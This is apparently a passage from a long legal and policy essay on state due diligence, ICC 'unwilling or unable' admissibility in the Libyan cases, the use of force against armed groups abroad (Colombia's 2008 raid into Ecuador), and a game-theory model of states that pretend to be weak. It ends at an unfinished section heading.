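Peter Tomka agreed with the majority about active support and the two later periods. He still voted against it because Zaire had known about the attacks before May 1997 and the Congo had given the Court no credible information about any genuine attempt to prevent them. Tomka (2005), in *Declaration of Judge Tomka*, accepts that a state can do its best and still fail to protect its neighbour, so harm does not prove a breach. But in his view the harm "creates the presumption" of a breach, which the host state must rebut by showing that it made "all good efforts".

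Tomka did not accept that the size of Zaire's territory, its mountains, or its government's absence from the border excused it from its duty to act. If a government's absence cancelled the duty, he argued, the neighbour under attack would have been justified in stepping in to end the attacks. Other governments stay out of a state's territory because it is supposed to govern that territory, so a weak state that disclaims responsibility for a region gives them a reason to intervene there.

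*Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans* (Kooijmans, 2005) describes African governments that tolerate armed movements because they lack the means to repel them. Kooijmans still thought that the state under the duty had to show "what efforts it has made" and what difficulties it had met. He examined the evidence by date and found that the Congo had shown an almost complete absence of government only for October 1996 to May 1997, during the first civil war. For the years before that, it had "not even tried" to prove that it could not act.

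Kooijmans and Tomka reached the same result, but their rules differ in one respect. Under Tomka's rule, the host state escapes blame by proving that it made an effort. Kooijmans would also accept proof that it was unable to take credible measures. He still thought that mountains could never excuse a state for making no effort, though they might explain why an effort failed.

### Who should have to prove it

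The argument for the majority's rule starts from the ordinary court practice that whoever asserts a fact must prove it. Kooijmans relied on this principle elsewhere in the same opinion, criticising the Court for ruling against Uganda on a point for which the Congo had offered no specific evidence. The Corfu Channel judges had also refused to shift the burden of proof merely because a state controls its territory, but they let the victim rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

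Fairness to weak states also supports the majority. Governments that struggle to police their territory often struggle to keep records as well. By 2005 the Congo was answering for the conduct of a fallen dictatorship, and after years of war, files on border patrols in 1995 may not have survived. A rule that requires such a state to document its efforts could punish it for poor record-keeping.

The case for Tomka's rule is that the host state has the evidence. An order to a police unit, a patrol, an arrest or a call to a data centre leaves traces in the host state's offices, where an outside government can see them only by spying. If the outside government has to prove toleration, the host state is safest if it does nothing, keeps no records and says it cannot control the mountains. Tomka's rule gives the host state a reason to act and to record what it did.

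We can test the rules on five imaginary host states that all received a clear warning and failed to stop the harm. The first three could not have stopped it, and the other two falsely claim that they couldn't either.

| Host state | Majority of the International Court of Justice: the outside government must prove toleration | Tomka: the host state must prove its efforts | Kooijmans: the host state must prove its efforts or its inability |
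|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, tried, kept records | No breach | No breach | No breach |
| Weak, tried, lost its records | No breach | Breach | No breach if it can prove its inability in some other way |
| Weak, did not try because it seemed hopeless | No breach | Breach | No breach if it can prove its inability |
| Pretender that does nothing | No breach, unless a leak or a defector exposes it | Breach | Breach |
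| Pretender that stages an effort | No breach, unless someone exposes it | Probably no breach, unless someone exposes it | Probably no breach, unless someone exposes it |

The majority's rule never condemns an honest weak state, but it also clears almost every pretender. Tomka's rule catches pretenders who make no show of effort, but it also condemns some honest states that are disorganised or have given up. Kooijmans's rule spares some of those honest states, because evidence of weakness often survives when evidence of effort doesn't. For example, a state's payroll or a foreign journalist can show that it had no police station within 300 kilometres of the border.

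A state can get around all of these rules by staging an effort, but it then has to send real officers to a real address, name them, and give a consistent account when foreign investigators ask what the officers found. This gives the investigators details to check, which they don't have when a government says only "we cannot."

Lawyers in many countries separate the burden of producing evidence from the burden of persuading the judge, which allows a compromise. The outside government would first show that it had given a specific warning and that the harm continued. The host state would then have to explain what it did, or what prevented it from acting. If it did, the outside government would have to show that the explanation was false. The accuser would still have to prove the serious charge of lying, but the host state could no longer win by saying nothing. The approach also suits foreign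 ministries, which can ask for the explanation long before any judge is involved.

The compromise also fixes a problem that Tomka's presumption would have online. Hostile traffic passes through rented or hijacked machines in rich, competent countries as well as poor ones. If harm alone raised a presumption of breach, honest governments would have to answer accusations every day about servers they didn't know existed. The presumption makes more sense if it begins when the host state learns of the harm.

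### The duty in cyberspace

The United Nations norm on the subject also depends on what a state knows. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on voluntary norms for the use of digital technology. Under norm 13(c), a state should not stand by when it knows that someone is using its territory for digital operations that break international law. A second group explained the norm in 2021. According to UNIDIR's summary of that group's report, a state counts as knowing when it is aware of such an act or someone has notified it in good faith. It should then take appropriate steps that are reasonably available and feasible to detect, investigate and stop the activity, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

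The 2021 report limits the expectation on a state under norm 13(c) to "reasonable steps within its capacity". It adds that a state which knows of an attack but lacks the capacity to deal with it may consider asking other states or private companies for help. "May consider" is very weak wording, because a host state that turns down help which would have worked could say that it had considered asking and decided against it. The counterfactual definition of inability would class that state as unwilling.

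At least thirteen states say that the duty is binding in cyberspace: Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The Cyber Law Toolkit names Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada among those that present it as a voluntary norm. The toolkit has listed Australia as a supporter of the binding duty, but Australia's 2020 position says only that a state able to end the harm "should take reasonable steps".

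Whether the duty is binding or voluntary mainly affects what the injured state may do next. If it is binding, a breach gives the injured state a legal claim and may justify countermeasures, which are acts that would be unlawful if they were not a response to a breach. France takes this view, though it rules out the use of force on this ground. If the norm is voluntary, the injured state can still protest, cut aid or take other unfriendly steps that are lawful anyway.

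Most of these governments take the host state's means into account, but they define those means differently. Italy looks at technical and financial resources. Japan considers how serious the operation is and how much influence the state has over the attackers. Estonia includes "technical, political and legal capacities", but counting political capacity gives a state that is pretending an easy excuse, since a government can nearly always say that acting is politically impossible. Canada more carefully distinguishes between detecting an attack and responding to it. It would not normally blame a state with limited technical capabilities for failing to detect an attack, but would expect the state to respond once it knew.

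Customary law forms only when states widely follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Legal scholars who deny that the duty is binding find too little such practice or belief in cyberspace. Israel made a similar argument in 2020, noting that national computer emergency teams warn and help one another voluntarily. It also distrusts the analogy with pollution, the field where the duty is most developed, because a government can usually control or at least supervise a power plant, whereas networks are mostly private and decentralised.

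The sceptics add that due diligence is only a standard for how hard a state must try to meet a particular obligation, such as protecting embassies. Without a specific rule on cyberattacks, the standard would have nothing to apply to. On this view, governments that call the duty binding are describing the law they want.

Those who apply the duty to cyber operations can answer that the Corfu Channel principle was never confined to mines or ships. Norway reasons that the duty covers any hazardous activity that threatens harm across borders, and therefore cyber operations. This is a good argument about the principle but a weaker answer to the point about practice, because governments have announced the duty more often than they have held one another to it.

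Recent diplomacy has not settled the matter. In 2025, the Council of Europe counted 35 states and two international organisations that had published views on how international law applies to cyberspace. The European Union's common declaration, adopted in November 2024, covers due diligence, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, a record of UN talks. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea published positions in 2025 that also address it, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reported that 17 NATO members had their own positions in early 2026. Ten more relied on the EU declaration alone, and five, including Albania, had no position.

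The UN working group that finished in 2025 did not change the norm. Its final report, UN OEWG (2025), again described the agreed norms as "voluntary, non-binding". Digital Watch reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained during the negotiations that the draft did not adequately reflect the discussions of due diligence.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that clarifies and develops international law, took up due diligence in 2025 and appointed the New Zealand lawyer Penelope Ridings to lead the work (International Law Commission, *Due diligence in international law*, 2025). The commission debated her first report in July 2026. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to decide what kind of obligation due diligence is. He cited as a warning an earlier International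 Law Association study group, which ended without a workable method for comparing the duty across fields of law.

### A reward for staying weak

If the duty grows with a state's means, a government can limit its duty by staying weak. Suppose H is considering a cybercrime unit of sixty people. If H creates the unit, foreign governments will send it requests and blame H when it fails to act, whereas now H can keep answering that it lacks the capacity. It would be hard to show that any government has underfunded its police for this reason, and most have a strong motive to build such units, since criminals rob their citizens too. The danger is greater with a government that already prefers inaction, because it can use a rule that adjusts to capacity as a respectable excuse for not training anyone.

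Ignoring capacity would be worse, because a poor state would then owe the same performance as a rich one and would break the law simply by being poor. Oyarzábal wants the commission to take each state's ability into account while avoiding "a complete relativization of due diligence", and to examine how international cooperation could enable states to meet duties they cannot meet alone.

An older case suggests that a state cannot excuse a lack of diligence by pointing to gaps in laws that it was free to change. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built the *Alabama* and other warships for the Confederacy, and Britain argued that its laws had not given it enough power to stop them. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva rejected that excuse and ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million. H's government would face the same difficulty if it had spent five years saying that it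 had no legal power over private data centres.

Another answer is to require a minimum from every state. A legal text in the Cyber Policy Portal's database says states must put basic protective measures in place in line with their capabilities. Its examples of diligence include a cybercrime law, an emergency response team, national contact points and notifying the victim state of incidents. A response team takes money and skilled people, so a poor state may truly be unable to set one up. A contact point can be one official with a telephone, so a state that still lacks one after years of foreign offers to help can hardly blame a lack of means.

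## Two legal tests that name both unwillingness and inability

A court applying due diligence can judge a state's efforts without deciding why the harm continued. Two other legal tests use the words "unwilling" and "unable". Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) apply one when a state asks to try a suspect itself. Governments invoke the other, which is far more contested, to justify attacking an armed group on another state's territory.

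### When the International Criminal Court may take over a case

The ICC tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, so it cannot try ordinary ransomware cases. *Rome Statute Art. 17*, part of the Court's founding treaty, requires it to turn away a case that a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. The same rule and exception apply if the state investigated and then decided not to prosecute.

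Judges look for three signs of unwillingness. The state may be holding proceedings, or may have dropped them, to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility. It may have delayed without justification, in a way inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. Or its proceedings may lack independence or impartiality and also be inconsistent with that intent. All three concern the state's aim, so slow or biased courts aren't enough by themselves. For example, a government that improperly pressures its judges to convict a suspect isn't protecting him, so that pressure alone doesn't show unwillingness.

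A state counts as unable only if its national justice system has totally or substantially collapsed, or is unavailable, and as a result the state cannot get hold of the suspect, cannot gather the necessary evidence and witness statements, or cannot otherwise conduct the case. A state whose courts try people every week would have trouble meeting this definition merely by saying that it can't find one suspect.

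Article 17 protects a case only if the state is pursuing it or has already dealt with it. If the state has done nothing, the Court can take the case without finding out whether the state was unable or unwilling to act.

### Two Libyan suspects

In February 2011 the UN Security Council referred Libya to the ICC's prosecutor, while Muammar Gaddafi's government was trying to put down an uprising. In June the Court issued arrest warrants for Gaddafi, his son Saif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, for murder and persecution as crimes against humanity. Gaddafi died that year, and the new government asked to try the other two in Libya.

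The same three judges ruled on both requests in 2013. In May the ICC (2013) kept Saif al-Islam Gaddafi's case, but in October the ICC (2013) left al-Senussi's to Libya.

| | Saif al-Islam Gaddafi | Abdullah al-Senussi |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | A militia in the town of Zintan held him | The government held him in a Tripoli prison |
| Evidence gathered | A few scattered items | Witness and victim statements, written orders, medical records, flight documents |
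| Detained witnesses | Prosecutors could not reach two of them, in prisons outside state control | Prosecutors had a statement from at least one, and several former officials were in the same state-run prison as al-Senussi |
| Defence lawyer | Repeated attempts to find one had failed | None yet, but local lawyers had volunteered |
| Progress | None towards his transfer since his capture in November 2011 | The case had reached a pre-trial chamber, with a hearing in September 2013 |
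| Witness protection | Libya showed no working programme | Libya showed no working programme |

Custody was decisive in Gaddafi's case. Libyan law did not allow a trial in the defendant's absence if the authorities knew where in Libya he was, so he could not be tried until the militia gave him up. The government planned to train some of the militia's members as judicial police, who would then guard him in Tripoli. The judges had "no doubt" that it was "deploying all efforts" to obtain him, but eighteen months had produced nothing concrete, and they saw no evidence that this would soon change. Libya lost its claim to the case despite an honest attempt that might well have satisfied a duty of due diligence.

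Al-Senussi's lawyers cited the same disorder in arguing that his case should move to The Hague. They reported that militiamen had abducted a prosecutor working on it, though Libya called this an arrest and the judges could not tell what had happened. Someone had burned down a courthouse in Waddan, with all its files. Two witnesses had told the ICC's prosecutor that they would no longer testify because they feared for their safety. The judges accepted that the country was dangerous, but they asked whether the danger had stopped this particular case and found that it had not. Libya had sent al-Senussi and 37 co-defendants on to the next stage, and the September hearing passed without incident despite protests outside.

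The judges thus gave more weight to what a state had already shown it could do in a comparable case than to reports about the country's general condition. They found Libya unable to try one man and able to try another in the same year, though an index of weak states would have rated the country the same in both cases.

Libya could have lost a case it wanted to keep by admitting weakness, so its admission that it could not reach two witnesses was easy to believe. The same admission from State H is less credible because H hopes to be excused for being weak. The facts in the table don't depend on anyone's sincerity, and an outside government could ask H for their equivalents: whether it has detained the data centre's operator, what records it has collected, and when it last acted.

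### What the appeals and later events added

The Libyan rulings, though famous, offer limited guidance on willingness. After finding Libya unable to try Gaddafi, the judges declined to consider whether it was also unwilling. In al-Senussi's case they found no sign that Libya was shielding him, as might be expected, since he had served the government that the new rulers overthrew.

On appeal in May 2014, the ICC (2014) kept Gaddafi's case, this time because Libya had not given specific enough evidence that it was investigating the same case as the Court. Only Judge Sang-Hyun Song relied on the failure to obtain custody. Judge Anita Ušacka dissented because she thought the 2013 judges had used a mistaken and overly demanding test of whether Libya was investigating the case, and she wanted it sent back for a new decision. The appeal judges as a group therefore never endorsed the finding of inability.

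In July 2014, the ICC's appeals judges unanimously left the case against al-Senussi to Libya. The *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014) explains that proceedings inconsistent with an intent to bring someone to justice are generally sham proceedings that protect the suspect. Violations of a suspect's rights count only if they are so egregious that the proceedings can no longer provide any genuine form of justice. This keeps unwillingness close to its ordinary meaning, but it also lets a state pass the test while treating a defendant quite badly.

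The judges refused to admit new evidence on appeal, although much had changed since the first ruling. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2014) pointed out that the decision came amid a near breakdown of Libya's judicial system. A finding of ability can go out of date in months, so the Rome Statute lets the prosecutor request a review when new facts emerge.

Neither case ended in a way that would satisfy the victims of 2011. A Libyan court sentenced Saif al-Islam Gaddafi to death in 2015, and the ICC's appeal judges confirmed in March 2020 that the Court could still try him, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Saif al-Islam Gaddafi*. He never stood trial in The Hague and was living freely in Libya before his murder there on 3 February 2026, which the news site Justice Info covered in *Gaddafi's death, the last nail in an ICC coffin* (2026). In May the Court still could not close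 his case because it had no official death certificate, according to Libya Security Monitor's *ICC Deputy Prosecutor briefs UNSC on Libya developments* (2026).

In the same month, a Tripoli appeals court acquitted al-Senussi of all charges related to the 2011 revolution, as Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026) records. The acquittal might reflect weak evidence, pressure on the court, or a change in who held power in Tripoli. It doesn't prove the 2013 judges wrong, because they had to decide whether Libya could and would hold genuine proceedings, not whether it would convict.

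### Force against an armed group in another country

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against one another, but it preserves their right to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. Lawyers disagree about what a victim state may do when the attacker is an armed group based in a country that did not send it. Deeks argues that the victim may use necessary and proportionate force there if the host state is unwilling or unable to suppress the threat.

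She traces the idea to the law of neutrality, under which a country at war could act on neutral territory if the neutral state failed to keep the enemy from using it. In 1940 Britain believed that the *Altmark*, a German ship in Norwegian waters, was carrying British prisoners. It first invited Norway to bring the ship into Bergen and investigate, then raided the ship.

Deeks found that governments had long used the test but rarely explained what it required. She proposed six factors, drawn mainly from how governments had justified their own attacks. The victim state should first seek the host state's consent or offer to act jointly. It should consider how large, skilled and dangerous the group is, and how soon the next attack may come. It should ask the host state to deal with the group and allow reasonable time for a response, even if the host state has refused before. It can skip this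 request only if asking would damage its own defence, for instance because it has strong reasons to think officials would warn the group.

The victim should also assess how much control the host state has over the area and what its police and army can do. If the host state proposes a plan, the victim should judge it fairly and let it go ahead if in doubt. In Deeks's hypothetical, a thousand rebels in Bulgaria are attacking Macedonia, and Bulgaria offers to send police, but Macedonia thinks only the army could succeed. Macedonia should accept the plan if it is reasonable and reconsider if it fails. Finally, the victim should look at how the host state responded to earlier requests, and give that record less weight if the government has changed or its forces have improved.

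### Colombia's raid into Ecuador

On 1 March 2008 eight Colombian aircraft, flying on Colombia's side of the border, bombed a camp less than two kilometres inside Ecuador. The camp belonged to the FARC, a Colombian rebel group that had about 10,000 members in 2007 and carried out 349 attacks that year. The bombs killed its second-in-command, Raúl Reyes, and about twenty other people. Colombian soldiers then crossed the border to collect bodies, documents and computers. Nine hours later Colombia's president, Álvaro Uribe, telephoned Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, to tell him about the raid.

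Ecuador broke off diplomatic relations and sent thousands of troops to the border. Colombia first said its helicopters had come under fire from Ecuadorean soil, and later that it had been chasing rebels who fled across the border. Ecuador said Colombia had planned the raid in advance. Deeks mainly assumes the raid was planned when she applies her factors, since a real chase would have left no time for requests.

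Colombia did badly on the first steps. It did not seek Ecuador's consent, although the two countries had carried out three joint missions against the FARC, and it did not ask Ecuador to go after Reyes. When asked why not, Colombia's defence minister replied, "Because we didn't trust Ecuador."

Files on the captured computers later gave some grounds for this distrust. They indicated that Ecuador's security minister had met Reyes a month earlier, that the government had offered to transfer commanders hostile to the FARC, and that the group had given $100,000 to Correa's 2006 campaign. Interpol, the international police organisation, found that nobody had created, changed or deleted user files after Colombia seized the machines. That answers the accusation of tampering, but it doesn't prove that what the rebels wrote was true. Colombia also found the files only after the bombing, so they could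 not have justified its decision unless it already had similar intelligence.

The evidence about control and capacity was mixed. Ecuador had about 8,000 personnel on the border, and its foreign minister said that 11% of its soldiers and police were there, compared with 2% of Colombia's. But the area was dense jungle. Ecuador's army needed six hours to reach the bombed camp and had last patrolled the area a year before. Correa had appointed four defence ministers in little more than a year.

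Ecuador could also say that a request would have worked. In 2004 its police had detained another FARC leader, Simón Trinidad, during a document check in Quito, and the government had transferred him to Colombia. Ecuadorean officers claimed they had come within minutes of catching Reyes the previous November. However, Trinidad was arrested under an earlier president, and it is easier to arrest someone on a street in the capital than in a jungle.

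The earlier requests are the most revealing part of the case. According to a Colombian newspaper, Colombia's intelligence service had told Ecuador about FARC camps sixteen times and given the exact location of 25. Ecuador said it destroyed 47 camps in 2007 alone, but it did not appear to have detained or killed any FARC members in the period before the raid. An Ecuadorean officer who had helped destroy eighteen camps explained that the rebels always left before the soldiers arrived because they wanted to avoid a fight.

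Deeks notes that Colombia might have suspected coordination. Experienced guerrillas post lookouts, so an honest army would also often find empty camps. It could have helped to compare the camps that Colombia had reported with camps that patrols found by chance. If the rebels escaped only from the reported camps, someone was probably passing on the reports. Deeks could not even establish whether Ecuador had acted on all 25 locations.

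Ecuador's later actions suggest that priorities had mattered. During 2008 it mounted more than 100 battalion-level operations near the border, detained 20 FARC members and killed one. Its army had been catching nobody before the government sent it out more often. The raid was not the only reason for the change, since the pace of operations had begun to rise before it, and a shortage of resources still limited the results.

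Deeks calls the case a close one. If Colombia wanted to capture or kill Reyes, it could reasonably have concluded that Ecuador had shown no ability to do so. If Colombia would have settled for destroying the camp and recovering the computers, Ecuador had shown that it could at least destroy the camp. But Ecuador might never have handed over computers that implicated its own officials, so even this more modest request would have depended partly on its willingness.

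Other governments hardly discussed any of this. The Organization of American States passed a resolution that condemned the raid as a violation of international law but did not mention self-defence. Uribe promised not to repeat the raid.

### The case against the test

Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, disputes that the test is law. In an Opinio Juris blog post on a draft of Deeks's article, *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test*, he argues that neutrality law governs wars between states and so gives no legal support for attacks on armed groups. He adds that the International Court of Justice has required that a group's attack be attributable to a state before the victim may use force on that state's territory. He also accuses Deeks of ignoring cases that count against her position, including Israel's 1985 raid on Palestinian headquarters in Tunis, which other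 states condemned.

The published article included an appendix listing 39 cases since 1817, among them the Tunis raid. According to the appendix, the attacking government invoked the test or something close to it in only ten cases, which involved five governments: Britain, Israel, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Heller also quotes a footnote in which Deeks admits finding no case where a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation, as customary law would require. She had also found no state that rejected the test.

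In *The Absence of Practice Supporting the "Unwilling or Unable" Test* (Opinio Juris, February 2015), Heller counted only Britain and the United States as officially endorsing the test. That count looks low even for its date, because Deeks quotes Israel and Turkey using nearly the same words at the United Nations. Canada, Turkey and Australia made similar arguments about Syria later that year. Still, Heller is right that a government's excuse for its own bombing is weak evidence of what other states accept. He points out that the Arab League had rejected the test over Israel's attacks in Lebanon, though a reader replied that the League may have objected only to the scale of the force.

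A second objection is that the attacking state judges its own case. It decides whether to ask, how long to wait and whether the answer is good enough, usually on intelligence that it won't publish. The Security Council can review the decision afterwards but has little power to enforce its view, and none in practice against a permanent member that uses its veto. Deeks concedes that her factors somewhat favour states with the power and will to use force abroad, but replies that detailed criteria would restrain those states more than an empty phrase does. That is plausible for a government that cares about its reputation, but one that doesn't would learn to meet the criteria only in form.

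The burden also falls unevenly. Apart from Georgia, every state on Deeks's list whose territory came under attack after 1945 was in Africa, Asia or Latin America. A test applied honestly would produce some of this pattern, since armed groups choose places where the government is weak. But rich countries have sheltered armed groups too, and nobody expects Britain to attack the United States over money raised in Boston for Irish republicans.

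The last objection is the most serious for a state that is telling the truth about its inability. Even if its government has met its duty of due diligence, the unwilling-or-unable test lets another state bomb its territory, and its citizens may die because of a weakness nobody chose. Supporters answer that self-defence is not a punishment, and that a country under attack cannot be expected to accept more deaths because its neighbour is innocent. If the neighbour can't stop the attacks, they argue, force may be the only way to stop them.

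That answer works only when nothing short of force is available. One reader of Heller's 2015 post argued that a victim state should offer help to a host state that is unable to act, and that the host becomes unwilling only if it rejects the offer. Deeks's preference for consent and joint action is similar, but she does not require the victim state to offer equipment, training or troops before it attacks.

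### Why the test seldom separates the two

A finding of either unwillingness or inability is enough to permit force, so an attacking government gains little by working out which is true. The United States could leave the question open when it sent troops after bin Laden. Colombia never had to choose either, although its defence minister spoke of distrust, which suggests unwillingness, while the jungle and the missing patrols suggested inability. The ICC's judges similarly left willingness undecided in Gaddafi's case.

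Official statements that a host state was "unwilling or unable" are therefore nearly useless for identifying which states were pretending. Deeks's procedure would produce better evidence, because a specific request forces the host state to act, refuse or explain itself. But she would not require a request when the host state might warn the group, which is when suspicion is greatest.

The test also gives a weak host state a reason to exaggerate its strength. In 2002 Georgia said it was ready to restore order in the Pankisi Gorge by itself, when admitting that it was not would have helped Russia justify its bombing. A plea of inability that excuses a government under due diligence can expose it to attack under the law of self-defence if the harm is grave enough.

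### How far most cyber harm is from an armed attack

Digital harm is rarely that grave. Deeks suggests that the test could guide cyber operations through the territory of states not involved in a conflict, but she is writing about warfare. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and governments that apply it to hacking generally ask whether the scale and effects match those of a conventional attack. An operation that brought down airliners or burst a dam could qualify. A gang that copies a company's files and demands payment is committing theft and extortion, and victims' governments treat it that way.

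Ransomware against hospitals comes closer to being an armed attack because patients may die. But the deaths American experts have estimated were spread over many incidents, and it is usually hard to prove that a patient would have lived if the computers had worked. No government has used these deaths to justify bombing a country that shelters a ransomware gang.

The copies in State H might do more damage in a day than a gang does in a year, and the affected governments might then call the damage an armed attack. But they would also have to deal with a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, in which the Court considered whether an attack had been aimed at the state claiming self-defence. Nobody may have aimed the copies at anyone. Force would also have to be necessary, and it would not be if H's engineers could disconnect the machines with foreign advice. It would achieve little if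 the system was already running in other countries.

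## Why a state would pretend to be unable

Outside governments mostly want to punish states that shelter harmful activity and help states that are too weak to stop it. A state that shelters such activity therefore gains if those governments mistake it for a weak one.

Suppose a state, H, could stop a gang on its territory but would rather not. Let *V* be H's benefit from the gang's activity, *C* the damage sanctions would do to H, and *R* the value of the help H would receive if outsiders thought it weak. If H openly refuses to act, it gets *V* − *C*. If H says it cannot act, outsiders disbelieve it with probability *s* and impose the sanctions. Otherwise they send help. H can therefore expect *V* − *sC* + (1 − *s*)*R* from claiming inability, which is (1 − *s*)(*C* + *R*) more than it gets by refusing. This difference is positive unless outsiders are certain to disbelieve H, so H gains from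 the claim even if they would reject it nine times in ten.

Pretending also has to be better for H than doing what the outsiders ask. Leaving aside the cost of the police work, stopping the gang gives H nothing, so H pretends if *V* is greater than *sC* − (1 − *s*)*R*. When the help is generous and disbelief is unlikely, that expression is negative, and H has a reason to leave the gang alone even if H gets nothing from the gang.

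Some states still refuse openly, because looking weak encourages rivals and coup plotters. In 2002, Georgia had reason to fear that it would also encourage Russian bombing. Outsiders who catch a government lying may also stop believing it about other things.

This arithmetic takes *s* as given, but outsiders' disbelief depends on how many sheltering states plead weakness, and that number depends on how likely outsiders are to disbelieve them. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can deal with this mutual dependence.

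### A game with sponsors and hosts

In 2016 Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, worked the problem out for terrorism. Their game has three players: a government under attack, a terrorist group, and the foreign state where the group is based. The foreign state may be a sponsor, which wants the group to win and controls it. Or it may be a host, which wants the government to win but doesn't control the group. The moves come in this order:

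1. Chance decides whether the foreign state is a sponsor or a host. The government knows only the odds.
2. A sponsor decides whether the group attacks. On a host's territory, the group decides for itself.
3. The government sees any attack, but not who ordered it, and either imposes sanctions or keeps trading.
4. Chance decides whether the group gets the political change it wants.

The results depend on four numbers. The group's basic chance of success is *p* (earlier, *p* was the chance that H is telling the truth). The foreign state's capacity is *b*, which ranges from 1 for a very weak state to 2 for a strong one. The value of trade between the two countries is φ. A sponsor that orders an attack pays *k*, the cost of the weapons, money or bases it provides.

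A capable state strengthens the group if it is a sponsor and weakens it if it is a host. Sanctions reduce the state's influence in both cases, so they hurt a sponsored group but help a hosted one. The table shows the group's chance of success for the example values *p* = 0.3 and *b* = 1.4.

| Foreign state | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | *bp* = 42% | (*b* − 1)*p* = 12% |
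| Host | *p*/*b* = 21% | *p*/(*b* − 1) = 75% |

The government scores 1 if the group fails and 0 if it succeeds. It loses *b*φ in trade if it imposes sanctions, since trade with a capable state is worth more. Sanctions on a sponsor cut the group's chance of success by *p*, so the government's net gain is *p* − *b*φ. Sanctions on a host raise that chance by *p*/(*b*(*b* − 1)), so the government's net loss is *p*/(*b*(*b* − 1)) + *b*φ.

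Let *Q* be the probability, in the government's judgement, that it faces a sponsor. Sanctions pay when *Q* times the gain exceeds (1 − *Q*) times the loss, which works out as:

*Q* > [*p* + *b*²(*b* − 1)φ] / [*p*(*b*² − *b* + 1)]

Bapat and colleagues illustrate their results with *p* = 0.3 and φ = 0.18. At *b* = 1.4, the gain from punishing a sponsor is 0.048 and the loss from punishing a host is 0.788. Wrongly punishing an honest host therefore does about sixteen times as much damage as wrongly helping a sponsor, so the government should impose sanctions only if it puts the chance that the state is a sponsor above about 94%.

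Much of this caution comes from trade. If trade were worth nothing, the threshold at the same capacity would fall to 64%. So a government that trades heavily with a suspected sponsor has a reason to demand very strong proof, apart from any doubt about the facts.

### Why middling states are the hardest to read

A very weak state has little to offer a terrorist group. Sponsorship raises the group's chance of success from *p* to *bp* and costs *k*, so it isn't worthwhile unless the state's capacity, *b*, is greater than *k*/*p*. This threshold is about 1.17 when *k* is 0.35, as in the published illustration. If an attack comes from a state below the threshold, the government can infer that the group acted on its own, and it keeps trading.

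Strong states are easy to judge for the opposite reason. A capable host would reduce an independent group's chances so much that fighting would not be worthwhile, so an attack from such a country reveals that the state is a sponsor. But above *b* = *p*/φ, about 1.67 in the example, the government does nothing even though it knows it faces a sponsor, because it would lose more from the lost trade than it would gain by weakening the group.

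Bapat and colleagues treat Saudi Arabia in the 1990s as such a case. The United States suspected that Saudi charities were helping al-Qaeda, but sanctions might have raised petrol prices and American interest rates. The example fits the model awkwardly, because a single number cannot describe both the kingdom's great oil wealth and its missing financial records.

Between the two limits, a state is strong enough to be a useful sponsor and weak enough that a group might operate there without its help. No fixed policy works against such states. If the government always imposed sanctions after an attack, sponsors would stop ordering attacks, and the only ones left would come from groups in host states, where sanctions do harm. If it never did, sponsors could carry on safely. The solution is for each side to be somewhat unpredictable.

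Suppose the government starts out 95% sure that it faces a sponsor with a capacity of 1.4. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, such a sponsor orders an attack about 86% of the time. The government responds to about 15% of attacks with sanctions, just often enough to leave the sponsor indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Pretending therefore usually lets the sponsor escape punishment, even when the government is nearly certain of its guilt.

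If a more trusting government thinks a state is more likely a host than a sponsor and never imposes sanctions, only sponsors will attack from all but the weakest of the middling states. An attack then becomes evidence of sponsorship. Once the government begins to punish attacks for that reason, independent groups have a motive to frame their host by attacking, since sanctions on it would raise their chance of success from 21% to 75%.

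The players in this game do not communicate. The foreign state could announce that it is weak, but a sponsor would make the same announcement, so the government would learn nothing from it. The government has to judge by capacity and by whether attacks occur.

### How far to trust the 94%

One of the formulas gives impossible probabilities for weaker states. It sets the group's chance of success on the territory of a host under sanctions at *p*/(*b* − 1), which is greater than 1 whenever the host's capacity, *b*, is below 1 + *p*. With *p* = 0.3, this happens at capacities below 1.3, which cover almost half the range over which a government that begins 95% sure would sometimes impose sanctions. Bapat and colleagues cap a sponsored group's chance at 1, but their threshold formula applies no cap to a group in a host state.

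At *b* = 1.2, capping the probability at 1 lowers the threshold only slightly, from about 95% to 92%.

The formulas have a more serious problem even where they give possible numbers. In the table, the group has a 12% chance of success when its sponsor is under sanctions, although it would have had 30% with no sponsor. When its host is under sanctions, the group has a 75% chance, as though the host had changed sides. If sanctions merely cancelled the state's influence, the group's chance would return to 30% in both cases. Punishing a sponsor would then reduce the group's chance by only 12 percentage points and lose 0.252 in trade, so sanctions would never be worthwhile. If trade were worth nothing, the threshold would be about 42%.

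How much sanctions weaken an honest host is an empirical question that had received little study. In *Economic sanctions and the dynamics of terrorist campaigns*, McLean, Hinkkainen, De la Calle and Bapat (2018) noted that nobody had rigorously tested the fear that sanctions strengthen terrorists by weakening the state around them. The model explains well why sponsors imitate hosts and why outsiders hesitate, but the 94% figure shouldn't guide policy.

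### Whom the United States punished

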